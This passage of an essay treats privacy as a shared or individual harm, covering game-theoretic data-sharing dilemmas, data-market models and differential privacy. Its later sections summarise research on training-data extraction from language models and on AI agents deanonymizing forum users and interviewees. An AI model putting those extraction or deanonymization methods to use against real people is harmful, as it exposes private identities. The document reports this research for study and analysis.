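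An invented example illustrates the dilemma. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Each gains 5 units of benefit by sharing data, and each act of sharing harms every user, including the person who shares, by 0.02 units. Sharing therefore leaves a user 4.98 better off than not sharing, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 share, each bears 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 in harm and ends up at 5 − 20 = −15, whereas everyone would be at zero if nobody had shared.

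On these figures, when only a few people share, they gain and everyone else loses. At 250 sharers, they break even and everyone else is at −5. Beyond 250, even the sharers are worse off than if nobody had shared. A single user who refuses while everyone else shares does worst of all, at −19.98.

A large enough group of users could benefit by agreeing not to share their data. If 251 users agree, each gives up a benefit of 5 but avoids 5.02 in harm, so each gains even if nobody else joins. Each would gain more, however, by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Fairfield and Engel's remedies rely on experiments in which people cooperate more than this reasoning predicts.

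Fairfield and Engel stress that the dilemma would arise even if everyone cherished privacy equally, so the fact that most people share doesn't show that they are indifferent to privacy. In general, the dilemma arises when the gain from sharing is larger than the sharer's own part of the harm but smaller than the harm to the whole group. With 200 users instead of 1,000, universal sharing would harm each user by only 4, and everyone would end up 1 ahead.

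The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that the harm is a public bad. Suppose that each user's sharing harms one other person by 20 and nobody else, as when Ruth tells a chatbot about Helen. If every user does this to one person and has it done to her by another, each again gains 5, loses 20 and ends up at −15. The incentives are almost the same, but each harm has one victim, and someone could prevent it for her alone. The dilemma therefore shows that there is an externality, but not that the harm is a public bad. Every public good involves externalities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not every externality involves a public good. A beekeeper's bees may pollinate a neighbour's orchard, for example, without everybody sharing in the pollination.

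In a 2016 reply, Regan asks Fairfield and Engel to clarify what they mean by a group and to say more about the platforms on which groups interact. In the dilemma, each disclosure harms all 1,000 users equally, but in practice Ruth's chat may matter a great deal to Helen, somewhat to their parents and not at all to most ChatGPT users. The calculation also omits the platform, although a company can change both the gain and the harm from sharing by deciding what to offer for data and what to do with it.

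### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Some philosophers think clean air is not a truly shared good. It takes many people to keep the air clean, but each of them breathes it separately and would enjoy it just as much alone.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguishes goods that happen to be public from goods that are public by nature. A town's water supply happens to be public if the company can't cut off a single house, because the pipes could be changed to allow it. A tolerant society is public by nature, since nobody could hand out its tolerance in portions. Raz concludes that individuals don't normally have a right to goods that are public by nature, because one person's interest in living in a tolerant society is not enough to justify the duties it would place on everybody else.

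Jeremy Waldron's *Can Communal Goods Be Human Rights?* (1987) discusses goods such as solidarity and conviviality, whose value to one person can't be explained without mentioning their value to others. A guest can't enjoy the conviviality of a party if nobody else is having a good time. Denise Réaume (1988) called such goods "participatory" because people value taking part in them with others. Réaume doubted that individuals could have rights to them but thought that groups might.

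Most privacy falls short of this standard. Ruth would benefit from secure servers even if she were OpenAI's only customer. The clearest exceptions are places where people confide in one another. Suppose that people with Huntington's disease talk on an open web forum. Each member values the frankness of the others, and someone posting alone to an empty forum would have none of it. If members learned that a developer had copied their posts to train a chatbot and became more guarded as a result, they would lose something they could only have together.

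The philosophers' idea of a shared good doesn't match any one category in the economists' table. The forum's frank discussion is a club good, because moderators can exclude a member by banning them. It is also a shared good in Réaume's sense, since members can only enjoy it together. Clean air is a public good, but people enjoy it individually. Regan's phrase "collective value" could cover either shared or public goods, and someone who defends it should say which they mean, because a ban on copying forums would protect shared goods like the forum's discussion but do little for people worried about a server's security.

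### The removal test

A harm is a public bad for a group if no one can remove it for one member while it remains for the rest. If someone can, it is an individual harm, no matter how many people suffer it or who caused it.

By this test, the exposure of Helen's diagnosis is an individual harm, because OpenAI could delete the passages about her and leave every other chat as it is. When a civil servant keeps quiet about corruption, the loss to citizens is a public bad, because giving the missing information to one citizen would not undo the damage to how the country is governed.

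The word "can" has to mean "can in practice". A rich household can filter its air, but that doesn't make smog a private problem for the rest of the city. Whether one person can be exempted from a harm may also change as technology and law change. In 1999, the managers of Regan's shopping mall had no practical way to exempt one shopper from the hidden cameras. Software that blurs a chosen face would now make this possible, but it would first have to recognise the shopper. Sometimes a person can only be exempted from a harm by giving up some privacy. People who object to OpenAI's use of scraped information about them face a mild version of this problem, since the company may ask for their name and the relevant web addresses.

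A "yes" doesn't mean that individual consent is enough. Helen's harm is removable, but nobody asked her. The job applicant whose rivals have all handed over their chatbot histories also faces a removable harm, but she can't safely refuse to share hers. So the test bears on Regan's claim that some privacy is indivisible. It doesn't settle her claim that each person's privacy depends on everybody else having some.

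### Could markets handle the spillovers?

Some economists and free-market groups accept that privacy involves externalities but deny that the law needs to intervene. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most regulation, took this position in *Privacy Declared Public Good*, arguing against the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had written that companies have little incentive to protect the data entrusted to them. The institute argued that customer satisfaction is also an externality and that markets exist to resolve such problems. It said that openness brings large benefits, such as tailored search results and loans from bankers the borrower has never met, and that anyone who wants more privacy can still pay cash. It predicted that people would learn from their mistakes online, as they once learned not to burn themselves, and that companies would then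 compete to sell them privacy. It argued that a law would instead impose one level of privacy on people who want different amounts.

The comparison with customer satisfaction doesn't work, because a dissatisfied customer is a party to the sale and can take her money elsewhere, while Helen has no account to close. The comparison with fire is also weak, because people learn from fire by burning their own hands. In the dilemma above, each act of sharing does 20 units of harm and the person who shares feels only 0.02 units, or 0.1%, so she could share for years and learn very little. Paying cash is also a less independent choice than it looks, because its inconvenience depends on how many other people still do it.

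The think tank is more persuasive when it says that regulators can't assume people would have chosen privacy. If each act of sharing harmed every user by 0.004 instead of 0.02, universal sharing would make everyone better off by 1, and a ban would make them worse off. A uniform ban would also stop a user who gains 25 from sharing, perhaps because a chatbot helps her understand a rare illness, even though her sharing does more good than harm at the original figures. These are objections to particular rules, and they show why someone has to estimate the harm.

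In Buchanan's vaccination example, people buy a vaccine for their own protection and ignore the protection it gives others. If the number of doses is fixed and others benefit equally whoever gets them, the doses still go to the people who value them most. But when the number isn't fixed, people buy too few. Similarly, a market might do a reasonable job of determining which users share their data and still produce far too much sharing overall.

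Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people affected by a spillover can bargain their way to an efficient result if bargaining is cheap. In the dilemma, one user gains 4.98 by sharing, and the other 999 lose a total of 19.98. Each of them could pay her about 0.005 not to share, a quarter of what her sharing would make them lose. But to stop everyone from sharing, all 1,000 users would have to pay each other, in nearly a million tiny payments that cancel out. Each would also prefer to let the rest pay, which is the same problem Bob and Sally have.

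Property rights might make bargaining easier. Regan describes two proposals from 1996. Laudon proposed a National Information Market in which people sell information about themselves at a price set by supply and demand. The law professor Patricia Mell proposed that people own their "electronic persona", the file that identifies them, so that companies would need authorisation to disclose or reuse it. Regan finds Laudon's scheme cumbersome but agrees that privacy invasions result from market failure.

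Richard Posner, a judge and economist, had already objected in 1978 to giving people this much control. He argued that much of what people call privacy is a wish to mislead others about themselves, so stronger rights would shift harm onto the lenders, employers and friends they deceive. On this account, secrecy also has an externality. Regan replies that weak protection does harm too, because it leads people to stay offline or lie. Both effects probably exist, but her evidence is too limited to show which is larger.

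Mell's proposal would protect Helen better than the present system does, because if she owned the information that identifies her, OpenAI would need her permission as well as Ruth's. This works because the harm falls on Helen individually and she is easy to identify. Ownership could make things worse when each disclosure does a little harm to many people. A user who owns her data would sell it for any price above her own loss of 0.02, and the other 999 users would still bear the remaining 19.98.

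## Data about one person that reveals another

An information externality is the effect of one person's disclosure on what others can learn about someone else, whether or not that person appears in the record. Ownership rights like those Mell proposed would help Helen, whom Ruth's chat names, much more than they would help people whom a record exposes without mentioning them.

MacCarthy (2010), in *New Directions in Privacy*, treats this leakage as neutral in itself. If two customers of an online bookshop buy mostly the same books and one of them likes Agatha Christie, the shop can recommend her novels to the other, and most people welcome that. MacCarthy calls the leakage a "negative privacy externality" only when someone uses it to a person's detriment. Giving everyone full legal rights over their own data and requiring companies to ask before every use wouldn't prevent the leakage, because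 data from people who agreed would still reveal things about people who refused.

### Names, relatives and strangers

*Privacy Dependencies*, a law review article by Barocas and Levy (2020), sorts the ways one person's privacy depends on other people's disclosures. An observer may learn about Bob from his ties to Alice, his similarity to her, or his differences from her.

In the simplest case, a person's disclosure names someone else. Barocas and Levy call this a "passthrough", according to Natalie Ram's 2022 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Ruth's chat about Helen is an example. A related case is "bycatch", in which an observer collecting information about Alice also picks up information about Bob, as a police body camera does with bystanders.

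A disclosure can also expose relatives or associates whom it doesn't name. Huntington's disease passes from parent to child, so Helen's diagnosis means that one of her parents very probably carries the gene, and each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting it. Anyone who reads Ruth's chat learns that Ruth's risk is about 50%, as is that of any children Helen has. American police already identify suspects through distant cousins by searching the genetic profiles that people upload to consumer websites, even though the suspects never agreed to those uploads. According to Ram, American law mostly doesn't protect people against this kind of privacy loss.

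In the third route, an observer learns a pattern from some people's data and applies it to strangers. MacCarthy cites a study which found that people with obese friends were 58% more likely to be obese. The figure was 20% for people whose friends had obese friends, and 10% one step further out. A company that knows these figures and has a person's list of friends can make a rough guess about her weight, although she took no part in the study and has told nobody what she weighs. The same kind of research can also help people, since it suggests that health officials should work through smokers' friends to persuade them to quit. MacCarthy concludes that the problem lies in what people use an inference for.

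One person's disclosure can also reveal something about another. Suppose one of two people made a payment, and whoever made it was right-handed. If one of them mentions being left-handed, everyone knows the other one paid. People also draw conclusions from silence. When most college applicants submit their test scores, admissions staff assume the rest did badly, and when nine of ten job applicants have taken a polygraph, the employer assumes the worst about the tenth. Some institutions respond by withholding information about everyone. MacCarthy reports that most private high schools and over half of public ones in the United States had stopped giving colleges their students' class rankings, because the rankings helped only those at the top.

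### A case with two people

Suppose A and B each have a score for some trait, such as a tendency towards an illness. Scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 1. The correlation between A's score and B's is 0.8, which is high even for close relatives.

An outsider who knows nothing about B can be 95% sure only that B's score is between −1.96 and 1.96. Then A publishes an exact score of 1.5. The best guess for B becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A has removed 64% of the uncertainty about B, and the 95% range has shrunk to between 0.02 and 2.38. By staying silent, B can protect only the remaining 36%. B also has less to sell, because a company that wants to know B's score has no reason to pay for what A has already revealed.

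*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a data market in which one person's data reveals information about others. For every unit of variance a platform removes from its estimate of a user's trait, the platform gains 1 unit and the user loses *v* units, where *v* is how much she values her privacy. Society is therefore better off if the platform learns about her when *v* is below 1, and worse off when *v* is above 1. The platform offers each user a take-it-or-leave-it price for her data.

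In the model, data measure a trait with some random error, so the percentages are lower than in the simple case. With a correlation of 0.8, A's data remove 50% of the platform's uncertainty about A and 32% of its uncertainty about B. If both share their data, the platform's uncertainty about each falls by about 60%.

The lowest price a user will accept is *v* times the information her data add to what the platform knows about her. If B hasn't shared, A's data add 0.5, so A wants 0.5*v*. If B has shared, the platform already knows 0.32 about A, and A's data add only about 0.275, so A will accept 0.275*v*. Suppose both users value privacy at *v* = 2, twice what the information is worth to the platform, and the platform offers each 0.55.

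| Who shares, at a price of 0.55 | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −0.45 | −0.64 | +0.27 |
| Both | −0.64 | −0.64 | +0.09 |

If B shares, A loses 0.64 whether or not she shares too, so she may as well take the money. The same is true for B if A shares. The platform makes a profit of 0.09, and the two users lose a total of 1.28.

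In the 1,000-user dilemma that illustrated Fairfield and Engel's argument, each refusal to share spared every user the same 0.02 of harm, however many others shared. Here, though, a refusal protects less as other people disclose more, so a user can stop guarding her data even if she values her privacy as much as before.

This result depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers. At a price of 0.55, refusing is also stable, because neither user would share if she expected the other to refuse. To be certain of getting both sets of data, the platform would have to pay one user 1.00 and the other 0.55, but the data are worth only 1.19 to it. In this example, two users who trusted each other to refuse could keep their data from the platform. This lends some support to Regan's idea that one person's privacy is safe only if others keep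 theirs, though two people can coordinate much more easily than millions.

### What happens with more users

Whether the market is efficient depends on whose data are correlated. It is efficient if the data of privacy-conscious users, those with *v* above 1, correlate with nobody else's. If even one of them has data that correlate with those of a user with *v* below 1, who will always sell, the market is inefficient whenever the privacy-conscious users care strongly enough. They either lose privacy without selling anything or sell their data at a low price. If privacy-conscious users' data correlate only with each other's, the market is inefficient when their values of *v* are moderately high, as in the example with A and B.

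Even weak correlations between people's data can make a data market do more harm than good. In one of the paper's examples, ten people each value privacy at 0.9 and another ten value it more highly, with a correlation of only 0.05 within each group. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1 and each member of the second group values privacy at 2.5, the model's formulas imply that closing the market would make people better off in total.

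When the correlation between two users who value privacy equally exceeds about 0.85, the platform pays less for both users' data than it would for one user's. In this model, the price can fall almost to zero however much people care about privacy. Their willingness to give up data for little or nothing therefore may not show that they care little about privacy, though economists have often taken it that way. The price could also take a form other than money, such as a free chatbot account.

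The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly real users' data correlate. It also assumes that users can work out how much other people have revealed about them and weigh that against the price, which Ruth didn't do when she asked for advice about her parents. The results still hold when the platform knows only roughly how much each user values privacy or how strongly users' data correlate.

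The model also counts a loss of privacy only as an improvement in someone's predictions. Acquisti (2023), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, criticises economists for treating privacy as concealment in this way. Acquisti discusses research on HIV patients who refuse electronic medical records. An economist might describe their refusal as a cost of privacy, but on a broader view the patients have too little privacy, since they would share more if they could trust the clinic to use the records only for treatment. By the same reasoning, Ruth may have betrayed Helen's confidence even if OpenAI never predicts anything about Helen, and the model does not include that loss.

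### Competing platforms

In another version of the model, two platforms compete by offering prices at the same time. Each user joins one platform and decides whether to share data with it. Users benefit more from a platform when more people use it, and the model assumes that the service is always worth more to them than the privacy they could lose, so everybody joins.

Competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem, and it can create a new one. With a single platform, correlation among users who care little about privacy doesn't reduce total welfare. With two, some of these users may move to the rival because it has fewer people like them whose data would reveal things about them. Those who move are better off and data prices may rise, but splitting users between platforms makes the service worse for everyone, and total welfare can end up lower than under monopoly.

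When a privacy-conscious user resembles someone who readily sells their data, competition between platforms may again be inefficient. It can do better than monopoly if people benefit enough from being on the same platform, because the threat that they will all leave together can lead a platform to choose the best arrangement, although worse outcomes remain possible.

On this model, a choice between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would not be enough to protect people whose data resemble other users'. King and colleagues found that all six large American developers appear to train on chats by default. This fits the model, but it could also have a simpler explanation, such as users not reading the settings.

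Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tax set separately for each person could fix the market, but the government would need to know too much about everyone. They also propose "decorrelation", in which a trusted intermediary removes whatever one user's data reveal about another before passing the data to the platform. In the case of A and B, the platform would receive A's score minus 0.8 times B's, which is uncorrelated with B's score. But the intermediary needs B's data to calculate this, so B has to share them with the intermediary to keep them from the platform.

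### When other people's data help

Information externalities can also be positive. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) includes this possibility in a model of consumers, a shop, and a company that buys consumers' data and sells it to the shop. Each consumer has only a rough idea of what the shop's product is worth to her. The company also shares the pooled data with consumers, so she learns from other people's experience. The shop learns about her too and can charge her a personal price.

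Let *G*, which ranges from 0 to 1, be the share of the variation in a product's value to a consumer that a set of data explains. In the model, her welfare rises by half of any increase in her own *G* and falls by three-eighths of the shop's *G*. The externality is the change in her welfare when everyone else shares their data and she doesn't.

If consumers all have the same taste and already know exactly what the product is worth to them, they learn nothing from the pooled data, but the shop learns that value, and each consumer loses 0.375. A consumer can't avoid this loss by refusing to share her data, because the others' data reveal her taste, so the company doesn't need to pay her. It sells the data to the shop for 0.25 per consumer. The trade is profitable, but the participants together lose 0.125 per consumer.

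The opposite may happen with a new therapy. Suppose that its value differs from patient to patient but that the same health scare has distorted all their judgements. No patient can tell how far it has misled her, but the average of thousands of reports reveals the distortion and lets her correct for it. If her first impression was half error, the correction is worth 0.25 to her. The shop learns nothing about her in particular from the others' reports, so she would want 0.375 for her own data, while the shop would pay only 0.25. The company therefore can't make a profit on data that identify her, although sharing them would produce a combined gain of 0.125 per patient.

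Bergemann and colleagues therefore conclude that a data market can produce too little sharing as well as too much. This matters for chatbots because people learn from models trained on other people's writing. Their conclusion counts against a general rule that less sharing is better.

In the model, the company removes consumers' identities whenever doing so increases total welfare, and the shop then can't set personal prices. But as the number of consumers grows, each person adds less to the average, so the company pays each one less and eventually keeps the full value of the information. Similarly, removing names from chats, as OpenAI and Google do for some copies, can protect the people who wrote them without changing how much the company learns from the whole collection.

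### Dwork's smoker

*Too Much Data* counts it as a loss of privacy for someone when a company can predict her more accurately because of other people's data. Dwork (2011), a computer scientist who helped to invent differential privacy, uses a parable that challenges this view. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, so her insurance premiums rise, and they would have risen whether or not her records were in the study. The finding harms her, not her participation. The finding also helps her, because she joins a programme to stop smoking.

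If Mary's loss were a privacy violation, nearly all medical research would violate somebody's privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about an older measure of disclosure, which compares what an attacker knows about a person before and after a data release. By that measure, even revealing the general fact that smoking causes cancer counts as a violation.

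In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and others apply the argument to the US census. They were replying to researchers who had predicted people's ethnicity from their names and neighbourhoods, then questioned how well the census bureau's system protected privacy. They point out that such a prediction changes when the person moves, so it describes a statistical relationship, not a fact that the census has leaked about her.

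The objection is right about the study. No smoker could complain that the researchers had learned something about smokers in general. It would also be odd if Mary could veto the finding, since she would be deciding for every other smoker, including those who want to know.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy turns this distinction into mathematics. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output with some randomness in it. Let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

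Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Under ε-differential privacy, including or leaving out one person's record can't multiply the probability of any result by more than e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an insurer will turn Mary down after seeing the results of a study that leaves out her record. Adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 1.65%.

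The guarantee weakens for groups. Removing ten people's records one at a time can multiply the probability by up to 1.65 at each step, and by up to e^(10 × 0.5) = e^5, or about 148, over all ten. The same 1% could then rise as high as 99% without breaking the guarantee.

A hospital could meet the one-person guarantee by adding random noise to the number of its patients who have an illness before publishing it. With ε at 0.5, the usual method (Laplace noise) moves the number up or down by 2 on average. An observer who knows every patient's diagnosis except Mary's, and thinks she is equally likely to have the illness or not, can guess correctly from the published figure about 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. If the observer instead has to guess whether a whole family of ten has the illness or none of them does, the two possible counts differ by 10, which the noise hardly hides, and the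 guess is right about 96% of the time.

Relatives often share an illness, so differential privacy's promise about one person's record may mean less than it seems to. Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* raises this problem and proposes an alternative called dependent differential privacy. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a causal variant, in which one person's record changes only after any links between records have had their effect. Her relatives' records stay the same, so the comparison isolates what her own record contributed.

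For chatbot data, the promise covers the three routes very unevenly. If Helen's diagnosis appears only in Ruth's chats, and the developer treats everything Ruth wrote as one record, the factor of 1.65 also limits what the training reveals about Helen. The limit rises to 148 if ten relatives have each discussed the diagnosis with the chatbot, or if only Ruth has discussed it but in ten chats that the developer counts as separate records. The actual exposure may be much smaller than these limits. If the model has learned a pattern from thousands of strangers and applies it to Helen, the limit is too large to be meaningful. The designers intended this, because a definition that prevented such inferences would also prevent anybody from finding out that smoking causes cancer.

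### Is a prediction a privacy harm?

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff defends the opposite view under the name "predictive privacy". On this view, a harmful prediction about a person violates her privacy whatever data it came from. If Mary's insurer can work out the contents of her medical file accurately enough from other people's files, it knows as much as if it had found hers and will treat her the same way.

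This seems right about the insurer, and it doesn't conflict with Dwork's point about the study. Predicting something about a person requires combining a general pattern with a fact about that person. An insurer who applies the pattern to Mary singles her out, which researchers don't do by publishing it. It also matters how the insurer learned that she smokes. She may have disclosed it on a form, or the insurer may have guessed it from her friends, as in MacCarthy's example, without her disclosing anything.

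Barocas and Levy recognise that judging people by their similarity to others conflicts with the belief that each person deserves to be treated as an individual, but they accept that nobody can avoid generalising. According to Jotwell's review, they also observe that predictions can be objectionable for being too fine as well as too coarse. Coarse categories lump together people who differ. But when a company groups people by traits they don't know they share, those people have no reason to see themselves as a group or to object together.

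Some who worry about such predictions would describe the wrong differently. Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *It's Not Privacy, and it's Not Fair*, stress that people choose the data, the thresholds and the purpose behind any system that classifies others. The complaint would then be about fairness, as their title suggests. MacCarthy, too, wants regulators to ask whether a use of data causes substantial injury that people can't easily avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Congress took a similar approach in 2008, when it barred employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests. Before that, Jewish groups had worried that studies of inherited disease among Ashkenazi Jews would be used against the whole community, including people who had not taken part.

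Fairness doesn't seem to be the only concern, though. Suppose a chatbot company learns from thousands of conversations how people write in the years before they develop Huntington's, and its software finds the same signs in Ruth's messages. Many people at risk decide not to take the genetic test because they would rather not know. If the chatbot tells Ruth, or an employee reads the result, she has lost something even if no insurer or employer ever treats her differently. Dwork's argument doesn't justify this, because the company has applied the pattern to Ruth in particular. Deleting Helen's diagnosis from the training data wouldn't prevent it. Experiments would be needed to measure how often language models expose people through such predictions rather than by repeating their training data.

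## Harms from training data: individual or shared

Researchers have tested whether language models expose people by repeating their training data or by drawing inferences from ordinary text, but they have paid far more attention to repetition. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorized training data or with technical protections for chats, such as encryption. Less than 8% covered inference, the gathering of scattered facts about a person, or leaks by AI agents. Mireshghallah and Li consider these neglected problems more pressing. Some of them are also more widely shared, though fewer than one might expect under the removal test.

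### Personal details that a model repeats

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and it sometimes retains a passage well enough to reproduce it. To measure this, researchers usually take a training document that contains a detail such as an email address, give the model the words just before it, and check whether the model continues with the address. This test shows what the model has retained, but it overstates what a stranger could extract, since few strangers would have the preceding words.

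GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, correctly completed about 16% of the email addresses and about 4% of the phone numbers from its training data, according to *Private Memorization Editing* (2025). *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on email addresses and phone numbers from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Larger models leaked more, and repetition in the training data made leaks more likely.

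Prompting a model in a different language from the original text offers little protection against leaks of personal details. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected 16,700 email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from English web text, then translated the text preceding each one into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Small open models still produced some of the details when prompted with the translations, even though none of the translations in a sample they checked appeared online. Models with better multilingual skills leaked more across languages. Paraphrasing the prompt sharply reduced the leaks, even in English, so an attacker needs something close to the original wording.

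Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most such "leaks" are guesses. If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and her employer's website, a model can guess her email address without having seen it. The researchers tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages and measured how much of each address or number was already in the prompt. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses. In those cases the prompt contained 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when the model failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts that contained little of the address or number, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

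A correct guess can still expose someone, but deleting her record from the training data wouldn't have prevented it. Guessing also doesn't explain every result. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests a model on emails it saw during fine-tuning (extra training on a small, specialised dataset) and on similar emails it never saw. With the most effective prompting method, the model recovered 6.33% of the addresses in the emails it had seen and 0.11% of those in the others. If it had only been guessing, it should have done about equally well on both.

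The best-controlled experiment is Wei, Godbole and colleagues' *Hubble* (2025), which trained models of one and eight billion parameters on data containing inserted texts, including invented biographies. The researchers inserted each text between 0 and 256 times, chosen at random. The larger model could almost always supply the missing detail when given nearly all of a biography that had appeared 16 times, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Memorization was weaker when the same biographies were in a training set five times as large, and a smaller model given them only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end.

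These results suggest that a chat that appears once, such as Ruth's about Helen, is at much lower risk than a page that many websites copy. Wei and colleagues also inserted chats between users with invented personalities. When they gave the model a username and asked it to pick that user's personality from ten options, it did little better than chance. When they gave it a personality instead, it picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time, but only for chats it had seen 64 times.

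The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of conversations. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tests customer-service-style bots built this way. Without any context, up to 67% of the extracted details, such as phone numbers, were genuine, compared with at most 26% of the extracted complete records of what a user had asked for.

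*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that every commercial model tested could be made to reproduce thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel almost exactly. The longest passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words long. But a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, so this is weak evidence about whether models would repeat private chats.

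By the removal test, a repeated phone number is an individual harm, because the developer can delete one person's number before training and leave everyone else's. Removal is harder after training. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which models made to "unlearn" a fact in English usually retained it in Spanish or Chinese. Even if the number remains in the model, the harm affects only the person it belongs to.

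One of the protections is shared, though. If a larger training set makes each document harder to extract, then everyone whose data is already in it benefits when a developer adds more, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. This gives developers a privacy argument for collecting more data, but a weak one, because Wei and colleagues also found that the larger model memorized text after fewer repetitions, and developers tend to increase model size along with the data.

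### Traits that a model infers

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began most of the current work on inference. In one of its examples, a Reddit user complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn" but names no city. GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

*Beyond Memorization* tested how well nine language models could infer personal traits from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The researchers first spent about 112 hours recording what they could tell from the comments about eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. The best model matched their labels 85% of the time with its first guess and 95% of the time within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost and 1/240 of the time. Models could still infer many of the traits after commercial software had anonymized the comments. The labels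 were the researchers' own judgements, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, not with facts the users had confirmed.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete histories and fill in a survey, so they had real chats and confirmed facts about the people who wrote them. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked an open model to infer each person's country, gender and age group. The model's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often it is right when it names a category with how many of the people in that category it finds, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It reached most of its accuracy on country and gender with only the first 5% of a person's history.

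The score for country may overstate the model's ability to infer it. The researchers' filter searched for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so some place names probably stayed in the text. Brazilians who write in Portuguese are also easy to identify as Brazilian.

The model made systematic errors because it associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as being from other countries, often the US or UK, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit its stereotypes lose privacy, while an advertiser or employer using the same model would make wrong assumptions about the others.

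These are individual harms too, because a company can profile one user and leave another alone. But the remedy differs from the one for repeated details. Taking Ruth's chats out of the training data would do almost nothing to stop a model from inferring things about her. Preventing those inferences requires stopping the company from running the model on what she writes.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

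A model that can infer a writer's city, job and age can help identify the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and gave what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

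The researchers also built a system that works without web search. Given a LinkedIn profile, it looked for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. In their second test, matching depended heavily on what a person had written. They split the activity of each Reddit user who discussed films into two profiles and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision (nine in ten matches were correct), the system matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

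Chatbot conversations are also vulnerable. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues' agent apparently identified nine of the 33 who had discussed their past research, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews in the collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most of the other interviewees work outside science and may have no publications for an agent to find.

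Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about their lives on Reddit, so that they would know the right answers. They tested fifteen setups with different models. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. In six of the setups, between 89% and 97% of the claims made with high confidence were correct. An attacker could therefore discard the low-confidence claims and trust most of the rest.

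Common defences didn't work well. Even with the names of people, places and organisations masked, at least one model still identified 85.3% of a sample of interviews that models had identified before. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced their accuracy on the defence tests from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, so anyone who could read the search record would have it too.

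Developers can also use the chats they already hold to identify people. Some companies pass on their customers' prompts to an AI developer without account details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the developer could link these prompts to earlier conversations from named accounts. The researchers turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match. They correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers using coding agents, and for at most about 10% of ordinary chatbot users in groups of 500 to 1,500. In both cases, they wrongly matched about 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise them made almost no difference.

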